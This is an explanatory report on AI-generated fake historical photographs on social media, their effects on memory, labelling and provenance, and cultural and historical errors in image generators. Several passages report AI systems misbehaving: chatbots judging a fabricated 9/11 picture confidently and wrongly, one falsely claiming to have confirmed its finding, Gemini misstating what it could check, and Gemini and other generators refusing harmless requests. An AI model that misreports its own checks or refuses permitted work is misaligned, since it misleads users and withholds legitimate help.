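The posts had a modest reach. The median post had 115 likes and four comments, the most popular had 2,307 likes, and none went viral. News reports give a different impression because journalists write about the posts that spread widely. However, Possin filtered the searches for recent posts, which had little time to collect likes. Possin thinks the danger lies in the number of posts, and Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, told AFP that some sites were publishing such content once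 a minute.

### How a page earns money

Facebook pays creators through an invitation-only programme, and follower numbers seem to influence who gets in. Content farms therefore start by taking over or buying Facebook pages that already have followers. EDMO found that 90's History had been the official page of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office until March 2024. In August 2025 the BBC traced many of the fake Holocaust pictures to a network of creators in Pakistan, where people sell and rent pages to one another.

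People who make these images can get story ideas from chatbots. The BBC saw instructional videos on mass-producing fake history, including one in which a chatbot was asked for key historical events and its answers included the Holocaust. They can also use museums' posts, which supply names and show which stories people respond to. A chatbot rewrites the text and an image generator adds the picture, at almost no cost. The pages that EDMO examined each published between 10 and 50 posts a day.

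The operators don't need to advertise, because Facebook's recommendation system distributes their posts. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that up to 30% of what people see in their feeds comes from pages they do not follow. Someone who likes a post from Yad Vashem will probably see more posts about Holocaust victims, often from other pages. Sad stories about children make people stop, comment and share, and each reaction helps the post spread.

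Finally, Facebook pays for the reactions. Experts cited by EDMO estimate that it pays about $0.0065 per like, comment or share. One post by 90's History got 9,600 likes, almost 1,270 comments and more than 970 shares, which would come to about $77. Most creators earn $10 to $20 a day. A Pakistani creator, Fazal Rahman, told the BBC that a page with 300,000 followers could make $1,000 a month if it appealed to people in Britain, the United States and Europe, whose views earn about eight times as much as views from Asia. That would explain why 99% of the posts in Possin's sample address English speakers.

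Possin's figures also suggest that a farm can make money without viral posts. At EDMO's rate, a post with median likes, comments and shares would earn about 80 cents, so ten a day would bring in about $8 and fifty about $40. All these sums are rough. Facebook does not publish which pages it pays, so EDMO inferred that the pages were in the programme. The BBC could not verify any creator's earnings, including one account's claim to have made $20,000.

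Rahman does not make Holocaust images and did not at first know what the word "Holocaust" meant. Many of these operators probably have no attachment to the subject and treat it as one profitable topic among several. That is grim, but it also means they will probably drop it when it stops making money.

### The man in the red bandana

Welles Crowther, a 24-year-old equities trader and volunteer firefighter, helped to save at least a dozen people from the South Tower of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 and died when it collapsed. Witnesses remembered a man in a red bandana. There are no known photographs of the rescue. An AI-generated picture of the rescue went viral in September 2026, the week President Trump awarded Crowther a posthumous medal.

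In *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet*, Novak (2026) asked several AI systems about a fabricated photograph of the 9/11 attacks. ChatGPT judged it very likely genuine. xAI's Grok called it a well-known photograph of the attacks and conceded only under pressure that it might be fake. Anthropic's Claude identified it as a photograph of a re-enactment and, after a search, wrongly claimed to have confirmed this. Google's AI search summary attributed it to a 1999 television series about an earthquake. Claude and Google's summary correctly rejected it as a record of the attacks, but all four systems initially treated it as an image taken with a camera.

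This trial involved one journalist and one picture, and chatbots are not specialist detectors. But many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, and the chatbots gave convincing reasons for their wrong answers. A reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online, did better. It suggested that nobody had published the image before that week, which would be unlikely for a famous photograph from 2001.

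The rescue in the picture did take place, which may lower people's guard. The same goes for a more recent fake, which seems to show a masked activist spraying "Free Palestine" on a statue of Anne Frank in Amsterdam. Summers points out in *Anne Frank statue graffiti image is an AI-generated fake* that activists have vandalised such a statue several times in recent years, but the picture does not show any of those occasions.

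### Do fake photographs change memory?

Psychologists were studying how doctored photographs affect memories of public events long before image generators existed. In *Changing History* (2007), Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed 299 participants original or doctored photographs of two events, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing and a peaceful 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war. The doctored Rome photograph included added details that suggested unrest. People who saw the doctored Beijing photograph gave higher estimates of the number of demonstrators. Those who saw the doctored Rome photograph rated the march as more violent, recalled more damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join future protests. The doctored photographs affected both younger and older adults. Across two experiments, 16 of 27 statistical tests showed a significant effect.

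Nash (2018), in *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, tried the method on British events and found weaker effects. In the first of three experiments, 203 adults saw either a real photo of the 2012 Olympic torch relay or one to which an artist had added protest placards and riot police. The other two, with 174 and 217 people, used a photo of the 2011 royal wedding. In all three, people who saw a doctored photo thought protesters had made up a larger share of the crowd, and the pooled effect was medium-sized. The doctored photos also raised estimates of the number of arrests, but did not reliably change most other answers, such as how likely people were to attend a similar event.

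Pictures can also create memories of events that never happened. Nash describes a 2013 experiment by Frenda and colleagues, who showed people photographs of invented political events, including one of President Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. Nearly half said they remembered the events, and people were more likely to do so when the events suited their politics. Some of the effect came from captions. A picture of George W. Bush with a baseball star reflected badly on Bush only because the caption placed it just after Hurricane Katrina.

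The usual explanation is that remembering involves a guess about where a mental image came from. Someone who pictures riot police at the torch relay may no longer know whether the image comes from the day itself, from television or from a picture they saw five minutes ago. If the image feels familiar, they may take it for a memory of the event.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test with current tools. The researchers had 200 Americans look through 24 photographs for two minutes, then play Pac-Man for another two. One group then saw the same photographs again. A second group saw the set with 12 of the photographs changed using Photoshop's AI tools, for instance by adding a military vehicle or removing melting ice. The other two groups saw five-second generated videos, one group's made from the original photographs and the other's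 from the edited ones. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, and the researchers counted each wrong answer about the 12 they had edited as a false memory.

People who saw only the original pictures gave wrong answers 19% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw edited images and 39% for those who saw videos made from edited images. People who saw videos made from unedited images were wrong 24% of the time, which was not reliably different from the result for the originals. Those who saw videos made from edited images were also more confident in their false memories than those who saw only the originals (5.4 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale). The groups did equally well on the 12 pictures that nobody had edited, so the edits must have caused the extra errors.

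Generated pictures may mislead people no more than text does. In *Face/Off*, about 440 people watched deepfaked clips of film remakes that did not exist, and roughly half came to remember the remakes as real. But short written descriptions misled people about as often. If that holds for history, a fabricated caption may do as much harm as the picture above it, and the picture may matter mainly because it gets people to read the caption.

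### From individual to collective memory

Critics of fake historical photographs usually worry about collective memory, the shared picture of the past that a society keeps through schools, museums, families, films and anniversaries. The experiments tested something much narrower. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked people about photographs they had seen a few minutes before, not about events they had lived through. Sacchi and colleagues and Nash asked about public events, but most of these had happened within participants' lifetimes, and participants were questioned straight after a single exposure. None of these experiments tested whether the effect lasts for a month.

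They also leave out most of the context in which people ordinarily see pictures. Someone who sees the fake violinist may have read Primo Levi at school or visited a camp. Commenters may have pointed out the fake, as they did under one in five of Possin's posts. These influences could cancel out a small distortion, but repeated exposure on social media could make it worse. Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes a study in which participants were more likely to believe that an image showed something real if they had seen it before, whether it was a photograph or a generated picture. The effect was stronger among people who were generally sceptical. Repeated exposure is likely because content farms recycle one another's successful posts.

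A Roman who had followed the 2003 march had a memory of it that the picture could distort. But hardly anyone alive remembers Auschwitz, and about a quarter of Americans were born after the attacks of 2001. For people with no memory of an event, a fake photograph adds to what they have learned about it or gives them their first image of it. They might be easier to mislead, but the memory experiments did not test this.

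Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, come closer to that situation, because their participants had no memories of the events. They showed 212 Americans 40 headlines about things like accidents and strange phenomena. Twenty were false, with Midjourney images, and the rest were true, with real photographs. Participants believed a false headline more when they found its image more realistic and when they thought the image gave more evidence. But this is a correlation, and people inclined to believe a story may have found its image more realistic for that reason.

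The experiments make it plausible that fake photographs shift some people's beliefs about details such as the size of a crowd, but they are much weaker evidence that a society will come to misremember an event. A better test would follow similar people for a year or more and compare knowledge of the Holocaust between those who see a lot of AI slop and those who see little.

### Doubt about real photographs

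Many historians are more afraid that people will stop believing genuine photographs than that they will believe fake ones. DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh to this effect. Only a handful of genuine photographs from inside wartime Auschwitz exist, so there are few real images to compare with the fakes. The open letter states as fact that users increasingly question authentic documents.

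The evidence for this is thin, at least for Holocaust photographs. Sawicki told the BBC that people had begun commenting under the museum's own posts that the photograph was AI-generated. This shows that the mistake happens, but not how often, or whether those commenters would otherwise have believed the photograph. Some may have been deniers who had found a new excuse. Researchers could easily design a direct experiment in which they show fakes to one group but not another, then ask both about the same archive photographs.

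Guo and colleagues' findings are mildly reassuring. They repeated their experiment with 150 people who did not examine the pictures before judging the headlines. On a scale from 0 to 10, these people believed the false headlines at 4.4 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who had examined the pictures first. Both groups rated the true headlines at 4.8. Examining the pictures seems to have made people slightly warier of false stories without making them doubt true ones, though the difference is small and none of the headlines dealt with history. Labels did worse in the *Unspectacular Feed* experiment, where they also made people more sceptical of true claims.

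Rini feared that liars would dismiss real recordings as fake, and Novak notes that Trump has already dismissed authentic pictures and videos as AI-generated.

### Labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires makers of image generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, although legislators gave generators already on the market a few extra months to comply. Anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The act counts an image as a deepfake if it resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake scene from Auschwitz should therefore qualify, even if the people in it never existed. Makers of works that are evidently artistic or fictional must also disclose, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

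The act can apply to people outside the EU if the image is used inside it, but European regulators will struggle to enforce it against the owner of a Facebook page in Pakistan. The duty to disclose also falls on the person who makes the deepfake, not on the platform that shows it. Platforms are covered by the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest of them to assess and reduce the risks they create and mentions marking deepfakes as one way to reduce them. Wolfram Weimer, Germany's culture minister, reminded the platforms of their obligations under this law when he backed the memorials' demand for labels.

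In practice, labelling is patchy. Meta had labelled 34% of the posts in Possin's sample as AI-generated, with a rate of 52% for images but only 16% for videos. Even counting labels that the accounts added, 56% of the posts had none. Nearly all the posts date from before the disclosure duty took effect, so the figures measure voluntary labelling and can't show whether the law works.

Nash's experiments suggest that labelling every fabricated photograph would not solve the problem. In the torch relay experiment, some participants saw the doctored photo with a prominent note saying it had been "Photoshopped". They overestimated the number of protesters about as much as people who saw it without the note. Most participants probably noticed the warning, since 27 of 32 volunteers in a separate check could repeat the gist of it. In the wedding experiments, deliberately clumsy forgeries, including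 one with a police motorcycle that had no front wheel, misled people roughly as much as the good ones.

Corrections did better in Guo and colleagues' experiment. After participants read that a headline was false, their average belief in it dropped from 4.1 to 2.1. The realism of the image made little difference. Part of this drop may be obedience, because the researchers asked participants to answer based on what they had just read. But the correction probably also did better than Nash's note because it said that the claim was untrue, while the note said only that someone had altered the picture and left people to guess which parts. A "Made with AI" label has the same weakness. A label on the Kaufmann post reading "No victim of this name is known" would make clear which claim to stop believing, but somebody would have to check each case.

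### Taking away the money

If most of the fakes exist to earn money, the most direct remedy is for platforms to stop paying for them. This doesn't depend on viewers noticing or understanding a label. It also takes less from a user than deletion does, since platforms already decide whom they pay. It would not stop people who post fakes for political reasons.

Meta told the BBC that the fake Holocaust images did not break its content rules. It then removed the pages that the BBC had asked about, some of which the Auschwitz Museum had reported in June 2025, but for spam and inauthentic behaviour. A page that avoids both can therefore still publish the same pictures. Jewish News' *Facebook STILL hosting fake AI Holocaust images months after Meta alerted* found other such images online, and Digital Journal reported that some of the Hannelore Kaufmann posts were still up in January 2026, half a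 year after journalists had exposed them.

Groschek said that month that no American social media company had answered the open letter. Meta did tell German television that it had deleted a number of accounts and that users who break its rules lose their payments, according to *Amateur Photographer*. Meta also said that AI-generated content is technically hard to spot. TikTok told the memorials that it wanted to stop paying such accounts and introduce automated checks.

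The media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt has another explanation for the slow response. In Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), he says platforms currently have little interest in regulating any content because the Trump administration and its allies treat intervention as an attack on free expression. Platforms also earn advertising revenue from whatever holds people's attention, so they lose some when they remove a popular fake. Refusing to pay the person who made it costs them much less, and may be the demand they are most likely to accept.

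### Records of where a picture came from

A provenance record shows where a picture came from and what has happened to it since. It can be stored as information in the file or hidden in the picture itself as a watermark. Google puts a watermark called SynthID into images from its own tools, and TikTok said it was testing similar methods. These records help when present, but failing to find one proves very little, because the picture may come from a generator that does not add them.

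Novak asked Google's Gemini whether the Crowther picture contained a SynthID watermark. Gemini first replied that it could not check, although Google had given it that ability the year before, and then that it had found no watermark. A user could easily have taken this as proof that the photograph was real. In Possin's sample, visible watermarks appeared on a quarter of the videos but on only one of the 50 images.

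Real historical photographs need a different kind of record, because a photograph taken in 1944 could not have been digitally signed. An archive can vouch for the scan and record who took the photograph, who holds the print and how they acquired it. These records do not prove that the photographer was honest, but they give doubters evidence they can check, which a fake lacks. Publishers could help by always naming the archive beside the picture.

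Mareike Kelzenberg, a historian at the Sandbostel camp memorial, recommends two checks that need no new technology. Kelzenberg says that a picture that was online before 2023 is not AI slop, because such images were not yet technically possible, and that a post without a source deserves suspicion. Other common tips, such as looking for excessive sharpness, are becoming less reliable as generators get better at adding grain and blur.

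### Generated images in teaching

The memorials that signed the open letter say that AI can be useful in historical and political education if institutions develop standards for it. Mykola Makhortykh, who studies digital memory of the Holocaust, argues that memorials need new ways to reach people. In *The Mnemonic Paradox* (2026), Makhortykh observes that there is more good information about the Holocaust than ever, but memorials cannot count on it reaching audiences. Makhortykh suggests conversational digital avatars of witnesses and personalised history lessons from chatbots, as long as both use high-quality data and their developers take responsibility for them. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) lists other benefits of AI, such as helping the public interpret historical sources.

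Robert Williams of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance told the BBC that even well-meant projects that use AI to bring victims' stories to life could add to a sense that the history is made up. This objection is strongest against invented photographs, which substitute for evidence. It is weaker against a chatbot that helps a pupil read a deportation list or find a letter in an archive, because the pupil still looks at the evidence.

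Memorials also have to consider how their work will look next to the farms' posts. Possin notes that the fakes already use the memorials' methods, including a focus on one person's fate, long historical captions and appeals to remember. Of the 42 posts in the sample with hashtags, 27 used #neverforget. If a memorial published generated portraits, even carefully labelled ones, it would lose one of the few differences from the farms' posts that a casual reader can still see.

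## How image generators picture the past and living cultures

Content farms fake history on purpose, but image generators also make mistakes when people want an accurate picture. Someone who asks for a person listening to music in the 18th century may get a figure in headphones, and a request for a person in Switzerland may produce one in Bavarian lederhosen.

Generators make mistakes like these about both past societies and living cultures, often for the same reasons, but people from a living culture can object to the pictures.

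### Thirty thousand pictures of the past

*Synthetic History*, by De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić of the University of Zurich, is the first systematic test of how generators picture history. The researchers listed 100 activities common to every era, such as farming and travelling, and paired each with ten periods (the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and five decades of the 20th). Each prompt named only a person, an activity and a period. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each drew ten images for every prompt, producing a collection of 30,000 images called HistVis. Because the prompts for one activity differ only in the period, differences between the pictures show what a generator associates with each period.

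One association is style. The researchers trained software to sort images into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, which it did correctly 89% of the time, and then separated black-and-white photographs from colour ones. From the results they calculated a Visual Style Dominance score:

VSD(m, t) = maxₛ Pₘ(s | t)

Here Pₘ(s | t) is the share of generator m's images for period t that have style s, and the score is the largest of these shares. Stable Diffusion XL generated 1,000 images of the 17th century, ten for each of the 100 activities. No prompt specified an engraving, but the software classed 93% of the images as engravings, so the score is 0.93.

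| Period | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 0.93 engraving | 0.86 painting | 0.88 painting |
| 19th century | 0.61 engraving | 0.64 painting | 0.58 painting |
| 1910s | 0.73 black-and-white photograph | 0.82 black-and-white photograph | 0.75 black-and-white photograph |
| 1990s | 0.50 illustration | 0.96 colour photograph | 0.95 colour photograph |

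Images of the 17th century in the style of engravings give a narrow view of the period but not a false one, and viewers are unlikely to mistake them for photographs. The result for the 1910s is more worrying. A prompt for a person baking bread in that decade that doesn't specify a style will probably produce what looks like an archive photograph, which viewers could mistake for a real one.

Asking for a different style helped only a little. When the researchers told Stable Diffusion XL to make photorealistic images and avoid black and white, 83% of its images of the 17th century were still engravings. Its pictures of the 1910s mostly turned into paintings.

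### Laptops in the 1930s

An anachronism is something shown in a period when it did not exist. HistVis contains images of a vacuum cleaner in the 19th century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. To count such cases, the researchers had a language model list objects that might wrongly appear for each prompt and write a yes-or-no question about each object. For the 18th-century music listener, it listed audio devices and wrote a question about whether the person was using headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can interpret images then answered the questions for each picture, and the researchers used the majority answer.

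Stable Diffusion 3 did worst. The method flagged anachronisms in 20% of its 19th-century images and 25% of its 1930s images. Clothing was the most frequent anachronism, though its appearances were scattered. Audio devices were rarer, but when the language model listed them as a possible anachronism for a prompt, they almost always appeared in the image. The phrase "listening to music" seems to have influenced the images more than "18th century" did.

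The researchers checked the method against human judgment by showing 1,800 of Stable Diffusion 3's images to paid volunteers online. They kept 2,040 answers from the 234 people who had passed control questions. The method agreed with the majority of human judges 75% of the time, compared with 63% to 72% for each of the three models alone. But if the judges had found anachronisms in a fifth of the images, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 80% of the time. The rates of 20% and 25% are therefore rough.

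They may also be too low, because neither a language model nor an online volunteer is likely to notice a coat that is thirty years out of date. *AnachroBench* (2026), a newer test of how well AI models spot anachronisms, has a similar gap. It covers only objects that were invented or widely adopted after 1930, placed in images from 1870 to 1929, and leaves out cases that depend on when an object reached a particular country. For example, only a historian could tell whether an electric lamp belongs in a 1905 farmhouse, since it might be correct in one country but not in another.

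Experts are stricter judges. *Architecture inside the mirage* (Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial generators, including Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, with 30 prompts about building styles, building types and architectural details. Two architectural historians judged four images per prompt against criteria they had set beforehand. They accepted 42% of the images on average, from 32% for the worst generator to 52% for the best. Images of common subjects were accurate 2.7 times as often as images of rare ones, so errors are most likely where few people could recognise them.

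### Who lived in the past?

The researchers also checked whether the gender and race of the people in HistVis were plausible. They used face-recognition software to estimate the proportions in the pictures, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the expected proportions for each activity and period. Compared with GPT-4o's estimates, FLUX.1 drew too many men, even as cooks in centuries when most were expected to be women, but too many women in scenes of education from the 17th and 18th centuries. White people were generally overrepresented, though less so in pictures of the present.

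These comparisons depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o's estimates. "A person cooking in the 17th century" could be in India or the Netherlands, and no single racial breakdown is right for both. GPT-4o was also trained on much of the same internet data as the generators, so it may share some of their mistakes. A comparison of its estimates with historical statistics on education, farming and work found an average error of about 4.6 percentage points. But those statistics begin in the 19th century and cover gender and continent, not race, so they don't confirm the racial estimates for the 17th century.

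De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call their baseline a coarse approximation, not a substitute for historical records, but it can catch large errors. Few historians would dispute that women did most household cooking in the 17th century, so the male cooks are probably a real mistake. Smaller differences, especially in race, could come from either model.

### Are newer generators better?

The three generators in HistVis came out in 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the best ones of late 2026. Developers have begun to test for historical accuracy. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), for instance, checks whether a picture reflects the technology, clothing, architecture and way of life of the period it shows. But it does not repeat HistVis on current generators, so the evidence about them is indirect.

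*IMPLICIT-Bench* compares Stable Diffusion 3, the generator with the most anachronisms in HistVis, with OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2. An AI judge found that GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images, compared with 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3, so it should make fewer errors such as drawing headphones in the 18th century. But GPT Image 2 was no less stereotyped in the details that prompts left open. On a scale from 0 to 5 for stereotyped defaults, it scored 3.49 and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 3.22.

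### Gemini's Nazi soldiers

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew soldiers of several races when people asked it for pictures of Nazi soldiers. Google had been trying to correct image generators' tendency to draw white people by default. According to reports at the time, Gemini added words about ethnicity and gender to users' prompts before drawing the pictures. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) describe the result as diversity enforced regardless of what the user intended.

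Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature in August 2024, at first for paying users.

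For most prompts, accuracy and inclusion go together, although many people saw the episode as a conflict between the two. The prompt "a doctor" leaves the doctor's ethnicity open, and real doctors vary, so showing a range of people is both fairer and more accurate than showing only white men. Gemini mistakenly treated "a German soldier in 1943" the same way. The Nazi state persecuted and murdered people because of their supposed race, and a picture of its army as a mixed group hides this from the viewer.

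Other prompts are harder to answer accurately. Lisbon had many African residents in the 17th century, so an image of its markets would be wrong if it showed only white people or used the proportions of a modern city. An accurate image would depend on parish records and similar sources. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research suggesting that users accept diversity in generated images more readily when its context is clear. A caption about Lisbon's African population might therefore help users more than either default.

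An image generator that refuses to draw people avoids inaccurate pictures but also withholds accurate ones. Google's Nano Banana 2, for instance, returned nothing for many of the prompts about race, religion and professions in *IMPLICIT-Bench*.

### Dressed for the wrong occasion

The most visible stereotypes of living cultures involve clothes. For *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate 25 images per prompt of people from 16 countries at home, at work, cooking, shopping for groceries, hiking and playing sports. The generator drew Mexicans in sombreros both at work and playing football, and Egyptians on aeroplanes wearing the striped headcloths of the pharaohs.

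To measure the pattern, the researchers compared pictures such as "Person from Egypt cooking" with pictures of a "Person from Egypt". If people are dressed for the activity, the two sets should look different and get a low similarity score. The average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries, with Papua New Guinea highest at 0.88. The score covers the whole image, including the scenery, so it is only a rough measure of dress. Ghosh and colleagues call the pattern exoticism, meaning that a generator exaggerates a few features of a culture and keeps them regardless of the rest of the prompt.

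Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, tested far more countries and a newer generator. DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview each drew people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop, for a total of 2,060 images. People wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the images, including some that showed them jogging. Traditional dress was most common for countries in the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa, and its frequency also varied with national income.

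The 28.4% figure is not an error rate, because many people in the Gulf states wear traditional dress to a coffee shop, and Alsudais counted a football picture even if only a spectator wore it. The figure also combines both generators, so it doesn't show whether the newer one improved on the older. The pictures of runners are better evidence of error, because people rarely jog in ceremonial robes.

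### Neighbours mixed together

Noticing many of the errors takes local knowledge, so Kiden and colleagues asked people to judge pictures of their own cultures. Their project involved 59 people from 19 countries. In workshops, 34 participants discussed what to look for. Members of the research team and 16 other evaluators then assessed images of Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Gemini made the 312 images, three for each of 13 prompts per country, on themes such as family, breakfast and birthdays.

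Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and considered about half of those demeaning. Pictures of Irish families repeatedly included alcohol, and an Irish birthday party had the leprechaun hats and shamrocks of St Patrick's Day. Mexican evaluators suspected that the bright decorations in their pictures came from the Pixar film *Coco*, which is about a holiday that Mexicans celebrate only in autumn. Ugandan evaluators got pictures of thatched huts even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

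Other pictures blended a culture with its neighbours. Kazakh evaluators found Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese and Russian elements in supposedly Kazakh dress and architecture, and Korean evaluators found Chinese and Japanese elements. Blending is particularly hard for outsiders to detect. When Gemini drew Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, only the German speaker in the Swiss group objected, while the French speakers rated the pictures as coherent.

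The study was small, with two or three outside evaluators per country, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Pakistan's group averaged 0.53, South Korea's 0.01 and Nigeria's −0.06. Two men in the Nigerian group thought one picture of a Nigerian was fine, but the only woman, who was also the only evaluator in the group still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning. The researchers also suspected that the Gemini app was reusing parts of earlier results, so the images may have been more alike than its usual output.

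### Cultures that fail to appear

Erasure occurs when a generator leaves a culture out or replaces it with something better known. In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, a participant from Myanmar had tried "almost every AI platform" for pictures of Rohingya culture and never got a recognisable one. Safety filters can cause erasure too. Alsudais had to drop South Sudan, Sudan and Myanmar from a study because OpenAI's service blocked prompts that named them, even prompts for pictures of people drinking coffee.

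Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, present the largest collection of such failures in *Going PLACES* (2026). They organised red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. They avoided the biggest cities, ran workshops on AI safety and encouraged students to draw on local customs and write in any language. For each prompt, students saw 12 images from several generators without knowing which generator had made each image. Over several months, 524 people submitted 26,139 harmful pairs of prompt and image, along with their reasons.

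Many of the reasons describe the generator replacing something local with something more familiar. When students in Punjab asked for Indian regional dishes, including vada pav, a spiced potato fritter in a bun, they got burgers and French fries. The Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her veena, and pictures of Diwali showed Holi, a different festival. In Ghana, a request for a surgeon from the Ewe, one of the country's main ethnic groups, produced a white man operating on a sheep, apparently because "ewe" is also the English word for a female sheep.

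The students also found stereotypes within India. A prompt for gods worshipped in India returned only Hindu images, and pictures of Indian brides showed North Indian weddings. People abroad can mistake such pictures for accurate ones, since few of them know the alternatives.

The collection shows what can go wrong but not how often, because students kept only the failures. They flagged an average of 1.19 of the 12 images they saw per prompt, so even prompts that produced a failure may also have produced acceptable images. Some of the flagged images may offend but do not misrepresent anything. For example, some students objected to bad omens, such as a black cat crossing a road, or to people eating forbidden food that the prompt had requested. The participants were all university students, who are younger and better educated than most people in their regions.

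### The rewritten prompt

Prompt revision, the step that probably gave Gemini its diverse soldiers, can also insert stereotypes, and most users never see the revised prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected revised prompts from DALL-E 3 and two newer commercial systems, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts in English, such as "a living room", and made 31 more versions of each by adding a place and translating the prompt into a language spoken there. With the originals, that made 8,960 prompts.

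Their first measure shows how much mentioning a place changes the revised prompt. Software converts each revised prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors with and without the place. A score of 0 means that naming the place made no difference. The United States scored lowest on all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by Britain. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a Finnish living room should look Finnish, but the ranking shows that the systems' default when no place is named is closest to America.

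A second score measures flattening, the reduction of a place to a few stock words. It averages the share of inserted vocabulary that is distinctive to the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the words are distinctive and at least one of the top ten appears in 90% of the prompts, the score is (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55. Switzerland and Finland scored highest. The systems put snow and birches into Finnish prompts about advertising and politics. They added chalets and fondue for Switzerland, pyramids and hieroglyphs for Egypt, and deserts and palms for Saudi Arabia.

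A generator might draw fondue even from an unrevised prompt, so Urman and colleagues tested whether the revision was responsible for the flattening. They took GPT Image 1.5's revised prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India and gave both the original and the revised versions to two generators that don't revise prompts. An AI model described the resulting pictures. With the revised prompts, the flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on one generator and from 0.85 to 0.98 on the other. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the revised prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for Britain. India was partly an exception, because the generators added bindis and curry even with the original prompts, while the revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

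The experiment is convincing for those four countries and that one reviser, because each generator drew both versions and its own biases affected them equally. A smaller test on Switzerland gave a similar result, but the other places remain untested. Separately, Alsudais found that DALL-E 3's revised prompts contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the images with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others. This fits the same explanation but is only a correlation.

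### "Indigenous Australians" in a stock library

*How AI images are 'flattening' Indigenous cultures* (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025) discusses a case that combines several of these failures. The *National Indigenous Times* had reported that Adobe's stock library carried AI-generated pictures of "Indigenous Australians" who did not resemble Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. Some had random body markings with no cultural meaning. The library also offered AI-generated "Aboriginal artwork".

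Image generators sometimes mix up different peoples. McMullan and Stasiuk saw a generator put an elderly First Nations man in a Papuan headdress, and early versions of Midjourney produced what looked like African tribespeople for "Indigenous Australians". Generators also rely on stereotypes. Ghosh and colleagues found that Indigenous Australians and Indigenous Americans appeared in traditional headgear whatever they were doing. Indigenous Americans were shown in feathers even when the prompt specified caps, while Americans were shown in caps.

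Image generators also erase differences between peoples. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a particular place and community. Training images are not always labeled with the group that made an object or wore a marking. A generator that learns from captions like "Aboriginal art" cannot keep the traditions apart, so it produces a mixture that belongs to none of them.

Many of the "Indigenous art" pictures that McMullan and Stasiuk found on stock sites were clearly labelled as AI-made. A hotel that buys one for its lobby knows that no person painted it but may still think it follows a real tradition, and its guests may not see the label. McMullan and Stasiuk ask how anyone can sell these images as First Nations art when no First Nations person took part in making them. The sales may also cost Indigenous artists money, and the critics wanted to know whether Adobe had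 trained on these artists' work without consent.

If a generator learned to reproduce real body markings perfectly, viewers would no longer get a false idea of them. But the community they come from would have a new complaint, because signs that have meaning for its members would appear on invented people in travel brochures, and the community would have no say in it.

### Why the pictures go wrong

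One cause is a shortage of suitable training data. In *Homogenised Heritage* (2025), published in a special issue of the Hungarian journal *Disegno*, Iványi-Bitter, Bacsi and Szakács had evaluators rate generated images of architecture, fine art and folk art from eight countries on a scale from 1 to 7. The 87 Hungarian images averaged 4.22 for technical quality and 1.92 for how well they fitted the culture. Countries with a large online presence, such as France and the United States, did better than Hungary, Bangladesh and Thailand on every measure. The evaluators often disagreed, and the generators were older open ones, but the gap between technical quality and cultural accuracy is large. This gap is dangerous because a sharp, well-composed picture of a Hungarian costume looks trustworthy even when the costume is wrong.

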